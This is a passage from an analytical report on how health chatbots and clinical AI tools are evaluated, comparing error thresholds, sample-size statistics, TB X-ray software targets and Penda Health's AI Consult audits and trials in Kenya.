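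The override for serious dangers is separate from this count. An expert can refer a reply to the developers and the project's leaders, and if they agree that it is seriously dangerous, the team revises the chatbot and starts again. The framework therefore allows a 5% rate of ordinary problems but no confirmed severe errors. After a failure, the team should normally write new questions, because it could otherwise tune the chatbot to the old ones.

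The three English replies that the experts flagged mentioned an app that is not among the project's recommended services. The experts also flagged two long-winded replies among the 50 off-topic ones, but considered none of the five dangerous. Their agreement was 0.85 on the relevant replies and 0.96 on the off-topic ones. The Spanish version failed, with 68 acceptable replies, and nearly all its replies about medication were problematic. King and colleagues attribute much of this to their own set-up, in which Claude had translated the questions from English and some of the chatbot's reference documents were not in Spanish. The experts' agreement in Spanish was only 0.45, so they did not share a clear standard for a bad reply, and the figure of 68 is uncertain.

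Like the 5% limit, the numbers of questions and experts are pragmatic choices without supporting evidence. The rule that two experts must agree can also make the error rate look too low. Suppose each of three experts independently has an even chance of noticing a particular mistake. Two or more will mark it only half the time, so if a chatbot makes the mistake in eight replies out of 100, they will mark four on average, which is below the 5% limit. At least one expert will notice the mistake 88% of the time, which is a good reason to have the override.

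The agreement score is easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose two experts each flag four replies out of 100, but only two of these are the same. They agree on 96 replies, including 94 that neither flags, and the coefficient that King and colleagues use comes to 0.96. Cohen's kappa, a more common measure, comes to 0.48. King and colleagues avoid kappa because it can look misleadingly low when nearly every reply gets the same rating. But their coefficient is 0.96 here even though the experts disagree about four of the six replies that either of them flags.

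### Five per cent or one in ten thousand

The Coalition for Health AI, an American group that includes hospitals and technology companies, sets a limit for general health advice chatbots that is 1/500 of the one in Utah. Under its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, fewer than 0.01% of conversations should be flagged as unsafe by reviewers or automatic detectors, both before and after launch.

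Part of the gap comes from what each group counts. The Utah experts read every reply and had to mark any that named a medicine or gave advice on quitting without mentioning the recommended services, so an accurate sentence about nicotine gum could count as a failure. CHAI's definition is broad, covering harmful, misleading, toxic or inappropriate conversations, but a conversation counts only if a person or a program flags it. If an automatic detector misses nine in ten unsafe conversations, the reported rate is a tenth of the true rate.

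CHAI has looser benchmarks for other failings. At least 85% of answers should match reference answers, more than 90% of escalations should succeed, and fewer than 1% of users should report a distressing or harmful experience. A chatbot could therefore depart from the reference answer 15% of the time and still satisfy CHAI, if almost none of those departures were unsafe. For severe errors, King and colleagues are formally stricter than CHAI, since they allow none in their sample and CHAI allows just under one in 10,000. Definitions don't explain the whole gap, though. A conversation usually contains several replies, so counting by conversation should produce a higher failure rate, yet CHAI's limit is still much lower.

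A chatbot's measured error rate can vary widely depending on what counts as an error. In Nepal, Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026) collected about 14,000 questions from more than 9,000 people for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* and had four specialists label the replies. The specialists called 62.1% of the replies accurate and 13.8% inaccurate. Only 35.1% were "proper", which meant accurate, complete, relevant, in the right language and free of other faults. They labelled 98 replies unsafe, or 0.74%, although the paper elsewhere gives 0.32%. An evaluator could therefore report an error rate of 65%, 14% or less than 1% for the same chatbot.

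Even the lowest of these figures is 32 times CHAI's limit. Newer systems should do better, because the replies came from GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and a length limit cut 65% of them off in mid-sentence. The low unsafe rate may also be partly due to the questions. Sharma and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe if it dealt inadequately with life-threatening violence, abuse or mental health problems. Their users were chatting in group workshops, and sexual violence was among the subjects they raised least.

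### What a sample can show

Even with a fixed definition, 100 questions give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If a chatbot fails five of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. The three failures in Utah are compatible with a true rate from 1% to 8%, so the English version may exceed the limit even though it passed the test.

The chance of passing can be worked out for any true rate, assuming that the questions are independent and the experts catch every failure.

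| True failure rate | Chance of five or fewer failures in 100 |
|---|---|
| 3% | 92% |
| 5% | 62% |
| 8% | 18% |
| 10% | 6% |

A chatbot that gives a bad reply 8% of the time will probably fail the test. But if its developers test it three times, with new questions each time and changes in between that don't help, it has about a 45% chance of passing at least once. Anyone who relies on a pass should ask how many attempts came before it.

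An adviser that has no failures in testing may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% convention, the highest plausible rate is the one at which this chance is 5%. That rate is roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The last column below applies it to a helpline with 50,000 conversations a month.

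| Conversations tested, with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Bad conversations per month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

A deployer would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure to show that it meets CHAI's limit. One failure would raise the number to about 47,000. The Rwandan researchers paid their doctors $9.17 per assessment. At that rate, reading 30,000 answers once would cost about $275,000, and reading them three times would cost about $825,000. Few charities could afford that before launch. Automatic detectors are cheaper, but somebody has to measure how many failures they miss.

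Penda Health's audit of 100 cases with no unsafe output falls in the first row of the table, and so does a recent study in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients describe their symptoms to AMIE, a Google system, before an urgent-care appointment. A doctor watched each chat live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, or if the system might cause harm. No doctor needed to. By the rule of three, up to 3% of such chats could still require a stop. The doctors were told to correct lesser errors with the patient afterwards instead of stopping the chat, so the chats may still have contained errors. The patients spoke English, owned a computer and had already been assessed as not needing emergency care, so they were not typical of patients using a helpline in a poor country.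 Brodeur and colleagues also excluded women who were known to be pregnant.

Often, only a small share of the cases in a test can reveal a severe error. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) reports a test on 300 patient messages, of which only 26 were emergencies. The leading models made no severe misjudgements, but a model with that result on 26 emergencies could still miss about 11% of emergencies in the long run. The researchers warn against treating the result as a safety guarantee.

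For five failures in 100, the textbook method for error bars gives an interval of 0.7% to 9.3%, which understates the worst case. For zero failures, it gives an interval of no width, as if the system were certain never to fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives the 2% to 11% above. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also finds the textbook interval unreliable and the main alternatives all reasonable.

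Related questions make the sample even less informative, because a chatbot that gets one question on a topic wrong is more likely to get others on that topic wrong. Two of the three flagged English replies in Utah concerned digital tools, and the Spanish failures clustered around medication. If answers on the same topic had a correlation of 0.3, an invented but plausible figure, 100 questions with four on each topic would carry about as much information as 53 unrelated ones. Even if the chatbot answered all 100 correctly, its true failure rate could plausibly be nearly 6%.

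### What clean questions leave out

This arithmetic assumes that the test questions resemble the ones users will send. A language model writes tidy questions, but most users in Nepal typed Nepali in Roman letters, with varied spellings, and some switched to English when the chatbot misunderstood them. About one in ten questions was asked in Nepali but answered in English. The researchers later put 100 of the questions to GPT-4, a stronger model, and 21 of its answers were inaccurate, including 17 in which it tried to reply in Romanised Nepali. It did better when it answered the same kind of question in Devanagari, the usual script for Nepali. A test set in Devanagari would have missed most of these errors.

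Speech adds steps that a typed test skips. Suppose a phone service transcribes 95% of questions correctly, translates 95% of those correctly and answers 95% of what remains correctly. Testers who type clean English questions will measure 95%, but callers will get a correct answer about 86% of the time. The question sets that developers write for farm services can have the same weakness. Recordings of real callers are a better source of test questions, provided the team doesn't discard the inaudible or muddled ones.

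Users also have to work out what to ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the step from feeling unwell to having a well-formed question the "preformulation gap". Doctors help patients across it by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66. Test questions are usually already well formed, so they leave out this step.

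### Who marks the answers, and in what form

Experts can read the same reply and disagree about whether it is wrong. In Nepal, two specialists separately labelled 100 replies as accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76, which statisticians regard as substantial. But most of the replies in the study were assessed by only one specialist.

Laypeople are a poor substitute for physicians in rating a chatbot's answers. In an experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from three chatbots. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three chatbots favourably. The groups were small, but the result is a reason to be wary of CHAI's benchmark for complaints from users, who can't report an error they don't recognise. A panel such as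 the one behind the Indian maternal chatbot needs people who can spot a dangerous omission even when the reply is pleasant.

The form of the answer can affect the measured error rate as much as the choice of marker. A study published in *Nature Medicine* in early 2026 found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The figure came from variants of four written cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four cases to six leading models in several formats.

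| Format | Emergencies scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original exam-style question, answered with a letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style of message, answered freely | 50% |
| Patient's own style of message, answered with a letter | 21% |

Graders scored every "miss" in the second row as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" instead of "go to the emergency department now". Many of these replies told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high, but graders had to choose one of four categories. A doctor who reviewed a sample disagreed with the answer key on asthma and considered most of the replies safe, though this was only one doctor's opinion. The models also wrote a new reply for each format, so some of the difference between formats may come from the advice itself. Still, a deployer with an acceptance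 threshold of 25% would pass these models in two formats and fail them in the third.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found that 37% of the free replies included a question to the patient. Their test, like most, ended before the patient could answer. They recommend scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that evaluators can score the advice at the end of a conversation.

### A model alone and a person using it

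*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study at Oxford, provides the best evidence that a good test score may not carry over to users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best of five courses of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned each at random to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Participants handled up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group.

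| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

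Participants with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The table shows that information was lost in both directions between users and chatbots. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the first message left out important details, which the user supplied later in only seven of those. The models suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were not good at choosing between them. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

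Cheaper tests did not predict how well people would do when using the models. The researchers tested the models on medical exam questions that matched the scenarios, and in several cases the models scored above 80% while users succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, much more often than the human participants did, and the scenarios they found hard were only weakly related to the ones people found hard.

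The Oxford study tested models from 2024, and current ones are far stronger. In *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article on the website of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, the Oxford researchers reply that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. That may be less true of a system that leads the interview, such as AMIE, which questions patients before it offers an opinion. In the Boston study, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. The Oxford participants were also paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, and people with a real headache may describe it better, or panic and describe it worse. The control group had the internet and long experience of British health care, so we can learn little from the comparison about a woman in Bihar who has neither. But in her setting too, a score for the model alone can't stand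 in for a score for the person using it.

King and colleagues accept this and assume that a team will test its chatbot with users separately. Such tests need not be expensive. The Oxford team paid its 1,298 participants about £2,900 in total, much less than it would cost to have experts read 30,000 answers. It is harder to recruit people who have little schooling or no phone of their own. The Nepali team sent field workers to 45 municipalities and still could not reach enough elderly people, very young adolescents or people in rural areas.

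## Clinical decision support: chest X-ray software and the Kenyan clinics

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes accuracy targets for software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB), and each TB programme then picks its own cut-off. Few clinical advisory systems have such targets. Penda Health had nothing comparable when it introduced AI Consult in its Kenyan clinics, so its managers had to decide for themselves what was good enough.

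### WHO's minimum figures

About 10.8 million people developed TB in 2023, but health services diagnosed only 8.2 million, according to WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025). In surveys, roughly half the people with confirmed TB report no symptoms, so a clinic that waits for patients to come in coughing will miss many of them. A chest X-ray can find some of these cases, but many places have no radiologist to read it. Chest X-ray software gives each image a score that rises with the probability of TB. People who score above a cut-off, called the operating threshold, get a confirmatory test, usually a molecular test of their sputum.

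A target product profile is a specification for developers of new tests. WHO's 2014 profile set minimums of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, which articles such as *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding* still cite. The 2025 profile replaced them with three pairs of sensitivity and specificity targets, and developers can choose the pair that suits how programmes will use the test.

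| Use of the test | Minimum sensitivity / specificity | Optimal sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, as an accurate screen | 90% / 80% | 95% / 95% |
| With another screening test | 90% / 60% | 95% / 85% |
| Alone, where people have little access to care | 60% / 98% | 70% / 98% |

The figures apply to any technology, and WHO does not plan a separate profile for X-ray software.

WHO's modellers started from the confirmatory test and wanted about 5% of the people who take it to have TB. Researchers had evaluated these tests in groups with roughly that much disease, and a positive result is less reliable where TB is less common. The modellers also wanted the whole process to detect at least 60% of cases. For the minimum figures, they assumed that 1% of the people screened have TB. Among 1,000 such people, a test with the 2014 figures would refer nine of the ten who have TB and 297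 of the 990 who don't, so 3% of those referred would have the disease. Raising the specificity from 70% to 80% cuts the false alarms to 198 and brings the share to 4.3%, close to the target.

The test for places with little access to care fails one of these requirements because it leads to a diagnosis in only half of cases. WHO made an exception because it reasoned that a cheap, portable test could reach people whom existing services don't, and would improve on the care they now get. The rows of the table therefore compare tests with different alternatives, and WHO accepts a far higher rate of missed cases where the alternative is no screening.

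In WHO's illustration, 1,000 people, ten of whom have TB, take the accurate screen and then the confirmatory test. Twelve are diagnosed with TB, including eight of the ten who have it. The other four would presumably start months of treatment for a disease they don't have.

The group that agreed these figures included managers of national TB programmes, academics, charities and civil society representatives. WHO treated 80% agreement as consensus, discussed the points that fell short of that, and took public comments for a month. It describes the criteria as "indicative rather than absolute".

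WHO's recommendation on using the software is in a separate document and has a different comparator. Since 2021, WHO has conditionally recommended that programmes may use the software in place of human readers to screen people aged 15 and over for TB, and WHO (2025) kept that wording. The evidence came from three products that experts reviewed in 2020. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the recommendation extends to other products that prove no worse than those three. The same document lists as a drawback that the software checks only for TB, whereas a human reader might also notice another lung disease.

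In June 2025 WHO approved six TB-detection software products, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a notice on the website of EATG, a European HIV patients' group. WHO's *Screening and Triage of TB using Computer Aided Detection Software* sets the minimum performance requirements manufacturers must meet to get a product on WHO's list of approved devices, and WHO removes products that fail to comply.

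### Moving the cut-off

No single cut-off appears best everywhere, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, so WHO recommends that programmes run calibration studies. A programme can give a sample of local people both the X-ray screening and the confirmatory test, then count the cases each cut-off would have caught and the people it would have referred. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* reports that many researchers gave people without symptoms a sputum test only if their X-ray suggested TB. They therefore learned little about people with mildly abnormal X-rays, whom a lower cut-off would also refer.

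Suppose a programme uses software that scores X-rays from 0 to 100 to screen 10,000 adults, of whom 100 have TB. The accuracy figures in this example are invented.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases caught | People referred | Tests per case caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70% | 95% | 70 | 565 | 8 |
| 50 | 80% | 90% | 80 | 1,070 | 13 |
| 40 | 90% | 80% | 90 | 2,070 | 23 |

Lowering the cut-off from 50 to 40 finds ten more people with TB and sends 990 more people without it for a test. A programme that makes this change accepts 99 needless tests for each extra case. The local disease rate matters just as much. At a cut-off of 40, the programme would need about 90 tests per case in a district where 0.25% of people have TB, but only five in a prison where 5% do.

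Suppose the programme has only 1,200 confirmatory tests. At a cut-off of 40, it will use them up after screening about 5,800 people and will find 52 cases. At a cut-off of 60, it can screen about 21,200 people with the same number of tests and will find 149 cases. If the X-ray van can reach that many people, the least sensitive setting finds the most TB. However, about 64 people with TB will be falsely reassured, compared with six at the lower cut-off. The software meets WHO's minimum accuracy for screening at 40 but not at 60, so a programme may have good reasons to run an approved product at a setting that would not have passed.

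A cut-off that works well in one group can also miss many cases in another. Software of this kind has caught 86–91% of cases in parts of sub-Saharan Africa where TB is common, according to *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa*. In *Sensitivity and specificity of tuberculosis screening tools in people with diabetes*, one such product, CAD4TB, caught three of eight TB cases in people with diabetes at a cut-off of 60. Eight cases are too few to establish a rate, and the 95% interval runs from 9% to 76%, but the result is a good reason to check the cut-off in people with diabetes before relying on it.

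### Penda's audit and the doctors' panel

For most patients, a sputum test can show whether the X-ray software was right. AI Consult gives advice on problems ranging from rashes to chest pain, and no laboratory test can check that advice, so doctors have to read it and judge it themselves.

In 2019 and 2020 Penda added rule-based reminders to its medical records software. Within a year its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, though other quality work was going on at the same time. The rules covered only some common conditions. In February 2024 Penda launched the first version of AI Consult, which gave clinicians feedback from a language model when they pressed a button.

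The audit of 100 cases that reassured Penda's leaders dates from that version's early months. According to Korom and colleagues, Penda's quality team rated the outputs on a five-point scale, from 1 (actively harmful) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (outstanding feedback). The team gave 64 outputs a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and none a lower score. The notes for the remaining visit were too thin to judge.

Agweyu and colleagues had 30 Kenyan doctors review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024, when clinicians were still using the first version. Of the 115 potentially harmful outputs (7.8% of the total), the doctors considered 37 a major concern and 78 a minor one. They judged that clinicians had adopted the advice fully in 25 of the 115 cases and partly in 42, or 58% combined.

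The benefits were smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. In the abstract, Agweyu and colleagues report 118 consultations (8.0%) in which the tool led to a risk in the clinician's original notes being "fully mitigated". Their detailed results split these into 67 full corrections and 51 partial ones, so the share with a full correction is 4.6%. The same doctors found safety concerns in 547 of the original notes (37%) and thought the possible harm severe or life-threatening in 137 of them.

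Chance alone is a very poor explanation for why Penda's auditors found no harmful outputs in a sample of 99. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, as the panel estimated, the probability of finding none would be 0.922⁹⁹, or about 1 in 3,000. Even at 6.5%, the low end of the panel's confidence interval, it would be about 1 in 800. Either the auditors and the panel defined harm differently, or they judged it differently, or the outputs had changed.

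The definitions differed in at least two ways. Penda's auditors gave each output a single overall score, so a useful page of advice with one bad suggestion could still earn a 3 or a 4. The panel judged harm in a separate question, and it rated 86% of all outputs helpful. The panel also counted omissions, and in 37 of the 115 cases the output failed to mention an important possible diagnosis. An auditor looking for "actively harmful" advice might well not have counted those.

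Severity matters too. If Penda's auditors would have given a 1 only to what the panel called a major concern, the relevant rate is 2.5%, and a clean audit of 99 outputs would happen about 8% of the time, which is unlikely but plausible. On this reading, the audit was accurate by its own standard but was not evidence that harmful advice of every kind was rare.

The graders also differed. The auditors worked for the company that had introduced the tool. The panel's doctors came from outside, although Penda's human resources department recruited them. Before starting, they had to match reference answers on 30 practice cases, which four of the researchers, two of them from Penda, had agreed. All 30 doctors passed, but they still seem to have applied different standards. One doctor raised ten of the 37 major concerns. No doctor reviewed more than 120 records, so this one found a major concern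 in at least 8% of cases, compared with about 2% for the others. Only a tenth of the records had a second reader. When the researchers re-examined the major cases, they concluded that many were matters of judgement.

The software may have changed between the two reviews. The panel's records came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released three months after Penda launched the tool, so some or all of the audited outputs may have come from an older model.

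Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations during the three months the panel studied. If the panel's rates applied to all of them, about 2,900 would have included potentially harmful advice, and about 900 a major concern. These estimates are rough because the panel looked at only the most detailed of the four kinds of feedback. Penda started rolling out the second version on 30 January 2025, the same day it advertised for doctors to join the panel, so it couldn't have used the panel's findings when it launched that version.

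### How Penda set the alerts

Clinicians had often ignored the first version or not used it, so Penda made the second one run automatically. It checks the notes whenever the clinician moves on from one of five fields: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

Penda's clinical quality team moved the operating threshold by rewriting the model's instructions, because it could not adjust a score the way a TB programme can. Red alerts stopped the clinician, so the team reserved them for problems where harm was likely or would be serious. Yellow alerts covered the uncertain cases between red and green. Early designs had no yellow alerts, so they left out many useful but less urgent corrections. They also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

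The team was more lenient about gaps in the patient's history than about missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, which clinicians need to choose tests and make a diagnosis properly. Korom and colleagues accept that the gaps in the history were "not unreasonable" things to point out. In effect, Penda compared the model's standards with its normal practice and accepted some known gaps so that clinicians would keep reading the alerts.

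Outside doctors later reviewed a sample of visits without seeing the colours. The table shows how often they found an error in each part of the visit, grouped by the last colour the model gave that part.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

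The colours track the doctors' opinions for history, diagnosis and treatment, but are almost unrelated to them for tests. Even when treatment got a green tick, the doctors found a treatment error in a third of visits. A stricter threshold would have produced red alerts for some of the errors marked yellow or green, but it would also have interrupted clinicians more often.

Clinicians could overrule any alert, but Penda tracked how often they did by measuring the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last alert in at least one category was still red. For comparison, the model also ran silently for clinicians who couldn't see its alerts. At first both groups left 35–40% of visits in red. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed them their own rates and how they ranked against colleagues. Their rate fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%. The fall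 suggests clinicians had begun to act on the alerts. But pressure to lower their rates could also make clinicians less willing to overrule a bad alert, which weakens the argument that they are an independent check on the software.

### The 2025 study

Penda gave the second version to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and Korom and colleagues compared the two groups. They report 39,849 visits in total, although the counts for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them Kenyan, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

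| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that the doctors found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. For treatment errors, the shares were about 57% and 49%. So the tool appears to have prevented one treatment error in every 14 visits, but about half of the visits with the tool still had a treatment error.

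A commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, warns that the unusually high baseline error rate and a non-standard measure of diagnostic error may have inflated the benefit. The doctors also disagreed a good deal about whether a visit contained any error, with kappa scores between 0.22 and 0.29, well below the 0.76 that the Nepali specialists reached. Because the doctors didn't know which clinicians had AI Consult, random disagreement would hide a real difference more often than create a false one. A more serious worry is that they could judge only what the clinician had written down. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make their care look better than it was.

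When Penda phoned eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

Penda's incident reports provided the main check on safety. Staff filed seven for the AI group and five for the other, and reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. The tool failed to suggest a safer alternative in three AI-group cases, including one in which a woman in early pregnancy received an unsuitable drug. There was one death in each group. In the AI group, a baby with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after the tool had raised several red alerts and recommended oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably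 and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them. Staff can report only the problems they notice, so the 12 reports from almost 40,000 visits probably represent a small part of what went wrong.

OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis. That was a good reason to want a trial with a different funder and an outcome that patients would notice, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

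### The 2026 trial

Agweyu and colleagues ran that trial between April and July 2025, with funding from the Gates Foundation. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the second version and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Family doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool decided which cases qualified.

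| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

In the raw figures, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit.

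The two results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, or more likely to come back, the group with more patients there will have more failures whatever the tool does. In the following invented example, the tool cuts failures by a fifth at each of two clinics.

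| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, high risk | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, low risk | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 16 of 1,600 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) | 32 of 2,000 (1.6%) |

The tool helps in both clinics but looks harmful overall, because half of the patients treated with it come from the high-risk clinic, compared with only a fifth of those treated without it. The adjusted figure is the better guide because it compares similar patients. Confirming this explanation would require the failure rate at each clinic. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but their model shifts each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the 14 estimates aren't independent evidence. The trial also lost track of 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. With only about 100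 failures in each group, a few more failures among the missing patients could change the result.

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That would be a very large effect for software that only advises, in a chain of clinics that already audits its care. Under the same assumptions, a trial would need more than 40,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a reduction of about a quarter, which is roughly what the adjusted figure suggests. The result therefore rules out a dramatic benefit but not a modest one. The officers' notes did improve, with reviewers more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool, in line with the 2025 study. If those improvements help patients, the effect was too small or too slow for this trial to detect.

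### Whether the trial showed that the tool was safe

Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract. The University of Birmingham, whose researchers helped to run the trial, quoted one of them in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* as saying that AI "can be integrated safely" into clinical work. The evidence is that reviewers linked none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues later acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that they had not set a safety margin in advance.

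A safety margin is the most extra harm that researchers will accept from a new treatment, such as two extra failures per 1,000 patients, and they set it before the trial starts. They call the treatment safe enough only if the confidence interval rules out anything worse. Here the interval ran from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the tool would have met a margin of two. But nobody had set a margin beforehand, and meeting one chosen after seeing the results is very weak evidence of safety.

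The uncertainty is much greater for severe outcomes. The odds ratio for death or hospital admission was also 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94. At the upper end, the tool would nearly double a risk of about 4 in 1,000, adding roughly three deaths or admissions for every 1,000 patients. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so even a small part of that increase would matter. The data are equally compatible with a large reduction. Two academics estimated that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the backers decided not to extend the trial.

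The researchers also had experts review 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts.

| Experts' rating of the advice | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The last two rows add up to 4.2%, which isn't directly comparable with the 7.8% for the first version because the later review used different experts and a different scale, and covered only red alerts. The tool may have become safer, but a review of red alerts can only measure how often it interrupts a clinician with bad advice, not how often it gives a green tick to a dangerous plan. Omissions of that kind made up most of the major concerns in the earlier review.

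Officers followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The same experts considered the officers' choice justified in only 284 cases. Since the experts thought most of the advice was sound, they probably felt that officers should have followed more of it. Whatever their reasons, the finding casts doubt on Penda's original reason for confidence, which was that a clinician makes every final decision, because that safeguard works only if clinicians can tell good advice from bad.

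The trial compared the tool with ordinary care at Penda, which has laboratories, regular training and its own quality team. A rural public clinic might gain more from the same software because its care has more room to improve, but it might also be less likely to catch the software's mistakes. A newer model would probably give better advice than GPT-4o, but a deployer that switched would be relying on a trial of a different model.

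### Who decided at each step

| Decision | Who made it | Main evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a second version | Penda's quality team | Its own audit of 100 cases |
| Where red alerts should begin | Penda's quality team, after feedback from clinicians | Tests with clinicians at work |
| Give the tool to half of the clinicians | Penda's leaders | The audit, in-house tests and the clinicians' power to overrule |
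| Allow the trial | An ethics committee, two counties and the national research commission | The researchers' plans |
| Let the trial continue | An independent safety board, which first met after 1,000 patients | Reports of deaths and other adverse events |
| Not extend the trial | "Relevant stakeholders", whom the researchers don't name | The estimate of 100,000 patients |

Patients could decide only whether to take part. In the 2025 study, the ethics committee decided that Penda's general consent form was enough. In the trial, patients gave written consent after learning that an AI tool might assist the clinician.

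Kenya's medical device regulator could have asked for evidence about the tool itself, but it had placed AI Consult outside its remit, as device law in many countries does with software that only advises a clinician. The researchers therefore did not apply for the permission an experimental device normally needs. The ethics committee, the counties and the research commission were reviewing a research project, and the published accounts mention no maximum error rate that any of them imposed. A manufacturer of TB software can lose its WHO listing if its product falls below a stated minimum, but for AI Consult, Penda decided how many errors were too many.

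## Crop advisory apps and farm phone services

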